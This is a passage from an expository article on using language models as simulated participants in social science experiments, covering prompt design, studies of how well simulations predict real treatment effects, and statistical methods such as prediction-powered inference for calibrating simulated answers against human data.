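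The revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers' behaviour, so the improvement could come partly from the new role. Kong and colleagues help to separate the two changes, because they described the design while keeping the model in the role of a participant. All five of their models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) reproduced the human pattern only when the prompt included the description. With the description, GPT-4o's probability of buying fell from nearly 100% at the lowest prices to about 40% at the highest.

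Gui and Toubia also trained GPT-4o-mini on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. In some versions they added 10,000 records of purchases on Amazon, which are misleading because they include no decisions not to buy. The table gives the average error in the probability of buying:

| Training | Tested with the design hidden | Tested with the design stated |
|---|---|---|
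| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey answers, design hidden | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey answers, design stated | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey answers and Amazon records, design hidden | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey answers and Amazon records, design stated | 0.145 | 0.120 |

With the design hidden, the untrained model had an average error above 0.5, which is worse than guessing 50% for every product at every price, since that guess is never off by more than 0.5. Training on human answers reduced the error much more than stating the design did. Stating the design mattered most when the training data included the Amazon records, where it nearly halved the error relative to the model trained with the design hidden. These errors measure how well the model predicts purchases at each price. They can shrink without improving the model's estimate of the effect of price, which is the slope of the demand curve.

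The remedy adds only a sentence or two, but it gives up blinding. Researchers hide the design from human participants because people who guess the purpose of a study may give the answers they think the researchers want. A model told that the price varied at random from zero to double the usual price can easily guess that the study is about price sensitivity, and it may then give the textbook result that people buy less as the price rises.

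For simulations of interacting groups, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) takes the opposite position from Gui and Toubia, arguing that simulated people should know neither the hypothesis nor the design. The paper gave six recent models the instructions from 576 published simulations, and they correctly identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. It also repeated five experiments under stricter rules, and the reported effects often vanished or reversed. Those rules covered much more than hiding the purpose, so these results don't show what awareness alone does. A model that can name the purpose when asked also may not use it when answering as a participant. Still, the 65.2% figure suggests that hiding the design often fails to keep a model blind. When it fails, the researcher has the ambiguity of an unstated design without the benefit of blinding.

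The two positions can be reconciled. A researcher could follow Gui and Toubia's prompt, which tells the model that the price is random and that the customer doesn't know this, and which states no hypothesis. The model then forecasts other people's behaviour more than it simulates a respondent, which may suit someone who only needs the forecast.

In some harder tasks, telling the model the experimental design was not enough. Kong and colleagues simulated a crowdfunding experiment in which inventors could promise backers a bonus if a project failed to get funded. Among people, good inventions with a bonus got funded more often when inventors chose whether to offer it than when the bonus was assigned at random. GPT-4o produced the opposite result, even after reading a description of the design. It reproduced the human result only when the prompt also told it to update its beliefs with Bayes'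 rule and compare expected payoffs. That prompt nearly supplies the answer, and a researcher testing a new theory wouldn't know which reasoning to prescribe. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 reproduced the human result with only the description, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so without it.

### The right effect for an unknown reason

A model may produce a downward-sloping demand curve because it weighs price as shoppers do, or because it has recalled the law of demand. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* calls such explanations observationally equivalent, so it objects to replacing human participants even with a model that predicts well. Under its proposed standard, researchers can use simulations to generate hypotheses and forecasts, but simulations count as evidence about people only when researchers state the assumptions linking the simulations to people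 and try to disprove those assumptions.

Human experiments do not always meet that demanding standard either. Doctors can learn from a trial that a drug works without learning how. But the trial measures the effect on the people they want to treat, while a simulation measures it on a substitute, so applying the simulated result to people needs separate justification.

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) suggests a more direct way to find out what drives a simulated result. Researchers change the suspected cause, measure the effect on the result, and check whether the effect is the same across models and wordings. By this test, the explanations for the price curve are incomplete. Gui and Toubia showed that unstated facts move with the price and that stating the design improves the predictions. But they did not ask about the shopper's past prices again under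 the new prompt, so we don't know whether the improvement came from removing this drift. Fixing the competing price changed the curve, but this shows only that the model relies on that price when the prompt mentions it.

Drift could also explain why GPT-4o-mini overestimated the effects on belief in the climate simulations, if it simulated people writing to a child about the climate as if they were already worried about it. Or the model might exaggerate how easily such exercises change people's minds. A simple first check for drift would be to ask the simulated participants in both conditions how they voted before the study. Holding the right traits fixed should shrink the overestimate if drift is the cause, but a more detailed persona won't help if the model exaggerates the exercise's effect.

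## How well do language models predict the results of real experiments?

Despite these problems, simulated experiments did well in the largest test so far. In 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and three colleagues published *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* in *Nature*. They collected 70 experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers who ran the experiments had registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to report only the results they liked.

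Ashokkumar and colleagues derived their predicted effects from simulated respondents rather than asking GPT-4 how large each effect would be. According to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, they gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical people along with the experimental messages and survey questions, and asked how those people would respond. They then compared the simulated answers across conditions. The study therefore directly tests the kind of simulated experiment that the previous sections criticize.

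The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which are hard to match because averaging many people's guesses cancels out much of their individual error. The project's well-known correlation of 0.85 comes from an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which covered 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The published paper covers a slightly different set of experiments.

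GPT-4 could not simply have memorized all of these results, because the correlation remained high (0.90 in the working paper) for studies that had not appeared in print or online before its training data ended. Several openly available models also did well. GPT-4 may still have drawn on published experiments with similar messages, as human experts do.

Accuracy was lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many treatments on the same outcome, as the climate experiment did with its eleven interventions. One likely reason for the lower correlation is that such treatments often have similar effects, which makes them hard to rank. If each prediction equals the true effect plus an unrelated error, then

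correlation = σ_t / √(σ_t² + σ_e²)

where σ_t is the standard deviation of the true effects and σ_e that of the errors. With errors of two points, the correlation is 0.89 if the true effects have a standard deviation of four points, but 0.45 if they have a standard deviation of one. The predictions are equally accurate in both cases. A campaign that wants to choose among ten versions of a message is in the second situation, so it should expect a correlation closer to those in the megastudies.

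### Correlation and effect size

A correlation shows whether larger predictions go with larger real effects, but it ignores their scale. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a simulation predicts 3, 6 and 12:

| | Message A | Message B | Message C | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 1 | 2 | 4 | |
| Simulated effect | 3 | 6 | 12 | 4.7 |
| Prediction of no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |

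The simulated effects correlate perfectly with the true ones, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change a correlation. But their average error is twice as large as the error from predicting that no message will work.

The mean squared error shows what the correlation leaves out. If f stands for the predicted effects, t for the true ones and r for the correlation between them, then

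MSE = (mean of f − mean of t)² + (σ_f − σ_t)² + 2 × σ_f × σ_t × (1 − r)

Only the last term depends on the correlation. In the example, that term is zero, but the other two are 21.8 and 6.2, which add up to 28.

Predictions can correlate perfectly with the true effects and still get the direction of an effect wrong. If three messages have true effects of −1, 1 and 3 points and a simulation predicts 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is 1, but the first message backfires even though the simulation predicted a benefit.

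It therefore helps to report the slope of the line that best predicts the true effects from the simulated ones:

slope = r × σ_t / σ_f

In the first example the slope is 1/3, so a researcher who knew it could divide every prediction by three and get all the effects right. A slope of 1 means that differences between predictions are, on average, the right size.

According to Bickley, GPT-4 systematically estimated effects to be around twice their real size. If it had exactly doubled every effect, its average error would have equalled the average size of the true effects, the same as if it had predicted no effect at all, and halving its predictions would have removed the error. But the right correction varies between studies. In Li and Ji's climate simulations, GPT-4o-mini's average overestimate for belief was about three times the largest real effect.

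### Main effects, interactions and null results

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, running nearly 700 tests of main effects and more than 160 of interactions. Nature Computational Science published the study in 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the team chose experiments in which people react to an invented scenario because participants don't need to have experienced it.

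A main effect is the effect of one treatment averaged over everything else in the experiment. An interaction is how much that effect depends on another variable. If the earlier message about apartments raises support by ten points among renters and has no effect on homeowners, the interaction between the message and home ownership is ten points.

Each model reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects. The final preprint reports 46% to 63% for interactions. Noise in the human data probably explains some of this gap. With two groups of equal size, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the average effect, so the original studies measured interactions less precisely.

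The models did much worse where people had shown no significant effect, producing a significant one in 68% to 83% of these cases. A significant simulated effect is therefore almost no evidence that a treatment works. Suppose that half of all treatments work, and that a simulation gives a significant result for 77% of those and 75% of the others, which are roughly the midpoints of the two ranges. After a significant simulated result, the chance that the treatment works is 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.75), or about 51%, compared with 50% before the simulation.

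Cui and colleagues suggest that the simulated data may contain less noise and so reveal effects too small for the human studies to detect. This could be true in some cases, but the models also exaggerated effects that people did show. The models' effects were two to three times as large on the Fisher z scale, a transformation of the correlation between treatment and answer. A human correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a simulated correlation of about 0.38 to 0.54.

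The models also succeeded much less often on studies involving race, gender and ethics. The Tsinghua article reports that they tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms. This resembles the effect of alignment training on simulated hostility, though Cui and colleagues did not compare models with and without that training.

The 73% to 81% success rate may not carry over to new experiments, for two reasons. The original studies appeared in leading journals over the previous decade, so the models could have seen many of the results in training. The team also added explanations to the materials where a model had missed something. This is reasonable in a simulation, but a researcher without human results has less evidence for deciding which misunderstandings to fix.

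In late November 2026, *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* reported a smaller test with three foreign-policy experiments from 2022. In one, researchers describe responses to an epidemic in terms of either lives saved or lives lost, and people choose between them. In another, people judge whether a military incident was deliberate, and the treatment changes the number of deaths. The third measures whether people like a proposal less when it comes from an adversary.

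With detailed personas, GPT-4o simulations led to the right conclusion in all three experiments when people decided alone, including the lack of a significant effect for the adversary's proposal. Without personas, they showed a false effect for that proposal. The researchers also had GPT-4o agents discuss the cases in small groups, some of equals and some with a leader who made the final choice. The simulated effect had the same direction as the human effect in five of six comparisons, and four matched in both direction and statistical significance.

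GPT-4o was already an old model by then, and the human results had been public for years. The tendency to take more risks to avoid losses is also one of the best-known findings in psychology, so a model could predict it without representing these people well.

The simulation's 84% agreement with the human data on subgroup differences overstates how well it predicted them. For each of 108 combinations of task and personal characteristic, the researchers tested whether the characteristic changed the effect of the treatment. In the 91 combinations where the simulation and the human data agreed, neither showed a significant difference. The human data had six significant differences and the simulation had eleven, with none in common.

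This isn't strong evidence of failure either. Chance alone would produce about five significant results in 108 tests at the 5% level, so the six human differences may not be real. An experiment can show whether a model predicts subgroup effects only if the treatment's effect on people clearly differs between subgroups.

### Size in newer models

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B on 15 experiments. The models got the direction of the effect right in 79% to 83% of 42 comparisons. The effect sizes they predicted correlated with those measured in people at 0.54 to 0.70.

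The errors in size were enormous. Ye and colleagues measured them with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two conditions by the standard deviation of answers within them:

d = (mean with treatment − mean without) / standard deviation

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The average error was 0.80 for Qwen and between 1.25 and 3.90 for the other three models.

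Variance compression can inflate a standardized effect size even if a model gets the difference in means right. Suppose the treatment raises people's answers by half a point on a seven-point scale, and their standard deviation is 1.25 points. Then d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, is 0.4. A simulation with the same half-point difference but a standard deviation of 0.25 gives a d of 2.0. In one experiment, three of the models gave identical answers throughout a pair of conditions, so the standard deviation was zero and d could not be calculated.

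Cohen's d therefore combines errors in the mean difference with errors in the variance, and the large errors in d do not show that these models would be equally wrong about how many points a message adds. Researchers can check that by calculating the effect in the original units. Li and Ji did so, and their models still overestimated most effects on attitudes, so a lack of variance cannot fully explain the exaggerated effects.

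Low variance also helps to explain the false positives. With 100 people in each condition, a human effect of d = 0.1 gives a test statistic of about 0.7, below the 1.97 needed for significance. If the simulated answers have a third of the standard deviation, the same difference in means gives 2.1. People showed no effect in at least 14 of the tests, but each of the four models correctly produced no effect in only two to five of those.

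Ye and colleagues blame the additional training that makes models helpful and agreeable, and point out that the three leading models did worse than Qwen. Their explanation fits earlier evidence on alignment, but these models differ in many other ways. Comparing one model before and after this training would be a better test.

A newer model does not always exaggerate treatment effects. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half saw each headline labeled with an AI system's verdict, from "inaccurate" to "accurate". They simulated the same people with GPT-5.2 and two small open models, then ran the same analysis on the human and simulated answers.

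They report partial η², the share of variation in the ratings that a factor accounts for once the others are set aside. The last column gives the difference, in points, between ratings of headlines that favoured a person's own political side and those that favoured the other side:

| Source of ratings | Effect of the labels (partial η²) | Difference in effect by political affiliation (partial η²) | Own side minus other side |
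|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | Close to zero | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.168 | 0.011 | 0.00 |

The labels raised ratings on average in all three models, as they did in people. But with two groups of similar size, the human figure of 0.003 corresponds to a d of about 0.11, and Llama's 0.168 to about 0.90. A researcher who knew only that the models predicted the right direction could not have known whether the effect was barely noticeable or large.

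GPT-5.2 produced an average effect close to the one found in people, but it did not reproduce the modest difference between political groups in response to the labels. Gemma produced too large a difference between the groups and too small an average effect.

Hoq and Weninger then calculated how much the labels changed the average rating for 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label. The two models' changes correlated with people's almost equally well (0.86 for GPT-5.2 and 0.85 for Gemma), but GPT-5.2's were roughly the right size and Gemma's were much too small. This single experiment does not show that GPT-5.2 reliably predicts the size of changes in general.

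### Training models on past experiments

Ye and colleagues also tried to correct the exaggeration by fine-tuning Qwen, which means training it further on new data. Experimenters rarely publish each participant's answers, so the researchers created artificial respondents whose answers reproduced the published averages, standard deviations and effects of 63 experiments. They trained the model on these answers and other data about people's personalities and choices, and called the result Chiron. The training data did not include the 15 test experiments.

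Chiron's average error in Cohen's d was 0.22, compared with 0.80 for the original Qwen model, and its correlation with the human effects was 0.87. It correctly predicted no effect in 14 tests, compared with two to five for the other models. But it predicted only 20 of the effects that people did show, while the other models predicted 29 to 31. It predicted the right direction in 38 of 42 comparisons, only three more than the best of the other models, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

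An average error of 0.22 is still as large as a conventional small effect, and the size comparison rests on only 25 effects from eight experiments. But the improvement is large enough to suggest that the exaggeration is not inherent to language models.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used their dataset SocSci210, which contains 2.9 million individual responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. After training on part of it, a model with 14 billion parameters matched the distributions of human answers in new studies 36% better than it had before training. (An earlier version of the paper gave 26%.) When the training data included some conditions of an experiment, the match in its other conditions improved by 71%.

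These percentages measure how closely the simulated answers match the human ones, and a closer match in each condition doesn't guarantee a more accurate treatment effect. The 71% figure also applies only when a researcher has already run part of the experiment on people.

### Asking for the effect directly

A researcher who needs only the treatment effect can ask a model to predict the experiment's result directly, without simulating participants. The forecast can take into account that most treatments have small effects, or that similar studies found weaker effects than expected. A simulated respondent who has just read a message has no obvious way to use such knowledge. Direct forecasting also avoids user drift, because there is no simulated person whose traits could change.

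*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) was an early test, based on forecasts of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, ran a much broader test with an easier task. They took 1,261 conclusions from 276 economics papers about experiments in real-world settings. For each conclusion, the model chose among the true statement, its opposite and a statement that the two variables were unrelated. It chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with one third for random guessing.

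When Chen and colleagues asked about each conclusion repeatedly, the model was right almost every time on 71% of them and wrong almost every time on another 18%. Consistent answers could therefore be wrong, as in the simulated market research on plant-based meat. The model did worse on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, much as in Cui and colleagues' simulations. Most of the papers were old enough to have been in the training data, and the task didn't test predictions of effect size.

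*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well models predict effect sizes. Vivalt gave six models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked them to predict the size of specific effects. The models had no internet access, and each forecast only results that became public after its training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, had the fewest questions, with 862 from 21 papers.

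Vivalt expressed the effects in standard deviations of the outcome and averaged the squared errors, with equal weight for each paper. The table compares some of the models with two simple rules on the papers released since May 2026. The last column removes the estimated noise in the human results, for the questions where this was possible:

| Source of forecast | Mean squared error | With noise removed |
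|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

All the models beat both rules. The important comparison is with the rule of predicting no effect, because small errors are easy to get when most effects are small. The square roots of the last column give a typical error of about 0.12 standard deviations for GPT-6 Astra and a typical true effect of about 0.20. The forecasts were clearly informative, but their errors were more than half as large as the effects.

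The forecasts from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were nearly the right scale. Regressing the reported effects on each model's forecasts gave slopes of 0.86 to 0.90. If GPT-4's simulated effects had been exactly twice the real ones, its slope would have been 0.5.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also useful. Vivalt prompted each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result 75% to 83% of the time, and errors were generally larger when the range was wider. A researcher could use these ranges to direct money to the experiments whose results are hardest to predict.

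Some features of the sample probably made forecasting easier. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions, but most could not be matched to a result in the eventual paper. The studies also had unusually detailed plans, which often reveal what the economists expect to find. Forecasts tended to be better for studies with longer descriptions. A company with a rough idea for an advertisement could give the model much less information.

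These studies don't establish that forecasting predicts effect size better than simulation, because they differ in more than the method. Vivalt used models several generations newer than GPT-4, and economics trials instead of survey experiments. Ye and colleagues simulated respondents with current models, but they used yet another set of experiments and measured size in a way that penalizes low variance. Settling the question would take a study that tries both methods with the same model on the same unpublished experiments, and there seems to be none.

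Simulation also produces a whole distribution of answers, shows where respondents misunderstand a question, and lets a researcher examine any subgroup without writing a new forecasting question. These advantages matter little if the researcher only wants to know the average effect.

### Ranking, direction, size and subgroups

The evidence is strongest for ranking treatments, and a ranking doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose ten messages have true effects that average two points, with a standard deviation of one point. If effects and predictions follow a normal distribution, the message with the highest predicted effect will on average have a true effect of

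2 + 1.54 × r

where 1.54 is how far the best of ten random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. Picking a message at random gives two points. A correlation of 0.45 gives 2.7 points, one of 0.85 gives 3.3, and a perfect ranking gives 3.5. The campaign gains nearly half of what is possible even with the weak correlation, and exaggerated sizes do no harm because they don't change the order.

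Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. But the ability to rank messages also helps people with bad intentions, since a model that refuses to write harmful posts may still help somebody choose among existing ones. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to make people avoid COVID-19 vaccination.

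Predictions of an effect's direction are right about four times in five across quite different models and methods. This accuracy should be compared with that of a rule that always bets on the researchers' hypothesis, which would also score well in journals that mostly publish confirmed hypotheses. A predicted direction also doesn't show that there is any effect, since most of the simulations rarely produced a null result.

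Simulated effect sizes are too inaccurate for planning a study or deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost. A researcher who relies on an effect twice as large as the real one will recruit only a quarter of the people required, according to the formula Bisbee and colleagues used for sample sizes. Direct forecasts by the newest models are much more promising, at least for well-described economics trials.

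Evidence that language models can predict how treatment effects differ between groups is weak. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups, with some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples. But accuracy within each group doesn't show that a model can predict how the groups differ. If renters and homeowners respond to ten messages in the same way, a model that ignores home ownership will rank the messages equally well for both. A campaign deciding whom to send a message to needs to know how the message's effect differs between groups. Models reproduced only about half of the results on such differences in Cui and colleagues' experiments, and none of the significant differences in the foreign-policy study.

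## How can a simulated treatment effect be checked or corrected with human data?

A campaign whose simulation has done well on past experiments still doesn't know how wrong the simulation is about the next message. Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using human data to address this problem. In heuristic validation, researchers use the data to argue that simulated and human answers are interchangeable, then rely on simulated answers alone. In statistical calibration, they use the data to estimate and remove the simulation's error.

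### Why similar answers are not enough for a confirmatory study

Heuristic validation starts with questions or experiments that people have already completed. The researcher might check whether the model reproduces the direction of known effects, whether readers can tell its answers from human ones, or whether its stated reasons sound plausible. If the match is good enough, the researcher simulates related studies that have no human data. Hullman and colleagues cite researchers who found that GPT models reproduced several patterns from human trust games and took this as grounds for using such models to study human trust more broadly. The broader use may be justified, but heuristic validation gives no estimate of how far the simulated results could be from human ones.

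Ludwig and colleagues, whose results Hullman and colleagues summarize, worked out two requirements for replacing human answers with simulated ones without correction. First, the model's training text must contain none of the scenarios to which the researcher wants to generalize. Otherwise, a good score on the tested scenarios could come from memory. Second, the simulation's errors must not change the averages used to calculate the result. For a treatment effect, this means the average error must be the same in both experimental conditions.

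A simulation can predict most individuals' answers correctly and still get the treatment effect wrong. Suppose that real support for limiting zoning rules is 28% without a message and 33% with it, and that a simulation gets 95% of individual answers right in each condition. If all its errors understate support without the message and overstate it with the message, the simulated shares are 23% and 38%, so the simulated effect is 15 points when the real one is five. Egami and colleagues found a similar problem when they used artificial data to study labels produced by a model. With 90% of the labels correct, a regression estimate could still be off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

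Checking that the average errors are equal would take the human experiment itself.

These conditions matter less in exploration, where a researcher simulates many possible studies and runs the most promising ones with people. A wrong simulation may waste a human study or lead the researcher to skip a good one, but it doesn't enter the final estimate. A confirmatory study has no later step that would catch the error, so its confidence intervals have to contain the true effect at their stated rate.

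Exploring with simulations can still go wrong when effects are small, as they often are in social science. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations by Manning and colleagues that got the direction right for 10 of 12 causal relations, and the two failures were among the smaller effects. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish the results of each human study with the simulations that led to it, so that other researchers could learn how reliable simulated rankings are in their field.

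### Subtracting the simulation's error

Statistical calibration needs n real participants in each condition. The researcher simulates each participant under the condition that the person was in, then uses the same prompt to simulate a much larger number, N, of other people from the same population. If Y is a real answer and F a simulated one, the calibrated mean for one condition is

calibrated mean = F̄_N − (F̄_n − Ȳ_n)

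Here F̄_N is the mean of the N simulated answers, and F̄_n and Ȳ_n are the simulated and real means for the n participants. The term in brackets is the average simulation error. F̄_N and F̄_n have the same average over many repetitions of the study, so they cancel and leave the true human mean, however biased the model is. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference (PPI). The calibrated treatment effect is the difference between the two conditions' calibrated means.

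The next table applies the formula to invented figures for the zoning message:

| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers, large sample | 59% | 70% | 11 points |
| Simulated answers, real participants | 57% | 71% | 14 points |
| Real answers | 27% | 34% | 7 points |
| Average simulation error | 30 points | 37 points | 7 points |
| Calibrated estimate | 29% | 33% | 4 points |

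If the true effect is five points, the calibrated estimate is closer than either the raw simulation or the real answers alone. Without the message, the model predicted less support among the real participants (57%) than in the large sample (59%). This suggests the researcher happened to recruit slightly less supportive people, so the formula raises the human figure from 27% to 29%. With the message, the recruits were slightly too supportive, so the formula lowers the human figure from 34% to 33%.

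User drift does not bias this estimate, because the researcher measures the error separately in each condition. But the participants must come from the same population as the other simulated people, and the model must not have learned from the participants' answers. If the participants are volunteers who differ from the target population, the researcher must also reweight them. Ludwig and colleagues use a variant that predicts the error from people's characteristics and subtracts it from each simulated answer. This works if the researcher has modelled the error correctly.

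### How many people a simulation is worth

Subtracting the whole error is not always the best use of the simulation. A more general formula gives the simulated answers a weight, λ:

calibrated mean = Ȳ_n + λ × (F̄_N − F̄_n)

A weight of 1 gives the earlier formula and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, but the weight affects its precision. Let σ_Y and σ_F be the standard deviations of the real and simulated answers, and r the correlation between a person's real and simulated answers within the condition. If N is so large that F̄_N contains practically no noise, then

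variance = (σ_Y² − 2λ × r × σ_Y × σ_F + λ² × σ_F²) / n

The variance is smallest when λ = r × σ_Y / σ_F, which gives

variance = (1 − r²) × σ_Y² / n

A study without a simulation has a variance of σ_Y² / n, so it would need n / (1 − r²) people to be equally precise. If r is the same in both conditions, estimating the treatment effect without a simulation also takes 1 / (1 − r²) times as many people.

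| Correlation r | People needed without a simulation, for every 100 with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 110 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 133 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 196 | 96% |

More simulated answers cannot raise the gain above these limits. With N simulated people and n real participants, r² in the formula becomes r² × N / (N + n). At a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 14% with one simulated person per real participant, 29% with ten, and never more than 33%.

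A poorly chosen weight can make the estimate less precise than it would be without the simulation. If real and simulated answers have the same spread and a correlation of 0.3, a weight of 1 makes the variance 1.4 times as large. Researchers therefore usually estimate the best weight from the participants' data, but this also loses some precision. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed answers, the simulation helps only if the correlation exceeds 1 / √(n − 2), where n is the number of people in a condition. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 people and 0.10 with 100.

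Using the same people to choose the weight and calculate the estimate can also make confidence intervals too narrow. To avoid this, researchers can split the participants in half, choose each half's weight using the other half, and average the two results. This method raises the threshold for 100 people to 0.14.

In practice, the correlations have been low. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and that the combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues increased the effective sample size of two large social surveys by up to 14%, which implies a similar correlation. The GPT-4.1 digital twins described earlier had a correlation of 0.197, enough for a 4% increase.

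### Why matching the shares adds no precision

The formula for the gain does not include how well the distributions match. A silicon sample could have exactly the right share for every answer, but if it assigns those answers to people at random, r is zero and so is the gain. If a model instead halves every difference between people and adds 20 points to every rating, its distribution is badly wrong, but r is 1.

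Even perfect subgroup distributions may yield almost no gain. In the zoning example, 40% of renters and 16% of homeowners want to limit local rules. Suppose a model draws each simulated answer at random using only these shares. The correlation with real answers is then 0.07, for a gain of 0.5%. If the researcher uses the probabilities themselves, 0.40 for every renter and 0.16 for every homeowner, the correlation rises to 0.27 and the gain to about 8%. The probabilities vary far too little to represent public opinion, but they predict individuals better because they don't include the noise of a random draw.

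A simulation can also improve the estimate of a treatment effect even when it fails to predict the effect. If a message changes few minds, the survey-file simulator's answers without the message still correlate strongly with the real answers in both conditions. Researchers can therefore use these answers to correct for chance differences between the groups, while estimating the effect itself from the human data.

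The idea is much older than language models. Mani and colleagues note that PPI is equivalent to the difference estimator, a standard tool of survey statistics, and that PPI with an estimated weight is equivalent to the generalized regression estimator. Both use information already known about everyone in the population to improve an estimate from a small sample. A regression on age, party and home ownership can often provide the predictions instead of a language model, so the fair test of a language model is how much it adds to such a regression.

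### Mixed subjects designs

In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) use that name for a study that combines real and simulated participants in this way. They treat simulated answers as potentially informative observations and human answers as the standard for correcting them. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) extend the approach to randomized experiments, and they have published software for it.

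The software's manual, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), compares seven estimators on an artificial example. The researcher has $5,000 to spend, at $5 for each real participant and one cent for each simulated answer. For each estimator, the software finds the best way to divide the money:

| Estimator | Use of simulated answers | Real participants | Other simulated people | Standard error |
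|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | None | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0595 |
| GREG | Weight of 1 | 951 | 24,500 | 0.0443 |
| PPI++ | One estimated weight | 960 | 20,000 | 0.0439 |
| D-T | One estimated weight per condition | 960 | 20,000 | 0.0438 |
| DiP | Both conditions for each person, weight of 1 | 960 | 10,000 | 0.0438 |
| DiP++ | Both conditions, one estimated weight | 970 | 7,500 | 0.0434 |
| D-T DiP | Both conditions, one estimated weight per condition | 970 | 7,500 | 0.0431 |

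(Mani and colleagues use the name GREG for the version with an estimated weight, so readers need to check which one a paper means.)

The last three estimators run each simulated person through both conditions and average the differences. These differences vary less than the answers do if a persona who scores high in one condition also tends to score high in the other. The researcher then needs fewer simulated people, but the noise from the real participants stays the same. Since simulated answers cost little, the researcher can generate many of them, and the six methods that use them are almost equally precise.

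The large improvement over the difference in means comes from the artificial data. Van Loon and Kanopka generated simulated answers that correlate with the real ones at about 0.77 in the treatment group and 0.64 in the control group, roughly twice the correlations found in studies of people. At a correlation of 0.35, 970 participants would be equivalent to about 1,100, a gain of about 100 people rather than 900.

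Another example in the manual uses 200 participants and a true effect of 0.30. The participants' data alone give an estimate of 0.50, and D-T DiP gives 0.18. Both 95% intervals contain the true effect, but only the D-T DiP interval also contains zero. An unbiased method is right on average over many studies, but any single estimate can still be far from the true effect.

Van Loon and Kanopka recommend a pilot with about 100 people to measure the correlation before dividing the budget. A pilot of this size is large enough to rule out wildly optimistic assumptions about the correlation, but too small for precise planning. If the true correlation is 0.35, the estimate will usually fall between 0.18 and 0.52, which corresponds to a gain of 3% to 37%.

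Hullman and colleagues object that a researcher with enough participants to measure the simulation's error may do just as well using only the participants' data. At present this will often be true. A gain of about 10% is worth having in a large, expensive trial of, for example, a health intervention, but it hardly justifies the extra work in a small survey experiment.

### Simulated answers as surrogates

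Calibration within a single experiment needs human participants in both conditions, so it can improve a human experiment but not replace one. Persson and colleagues at Spotify ask when researchers could use existing human data to correct a purely simulated experiment. They adapt a method from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a surrogate, such as tumour size, because the outcome that matters, such as survival, takes years to observe. In their version, the simulated answer is the surrogate for a person's answer.

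The researcher starts with a human experiment and simulates its participants. From these data, the researcher estimates the average real answer Y of people who have characteristics x and the simulated answer y*:

μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*]

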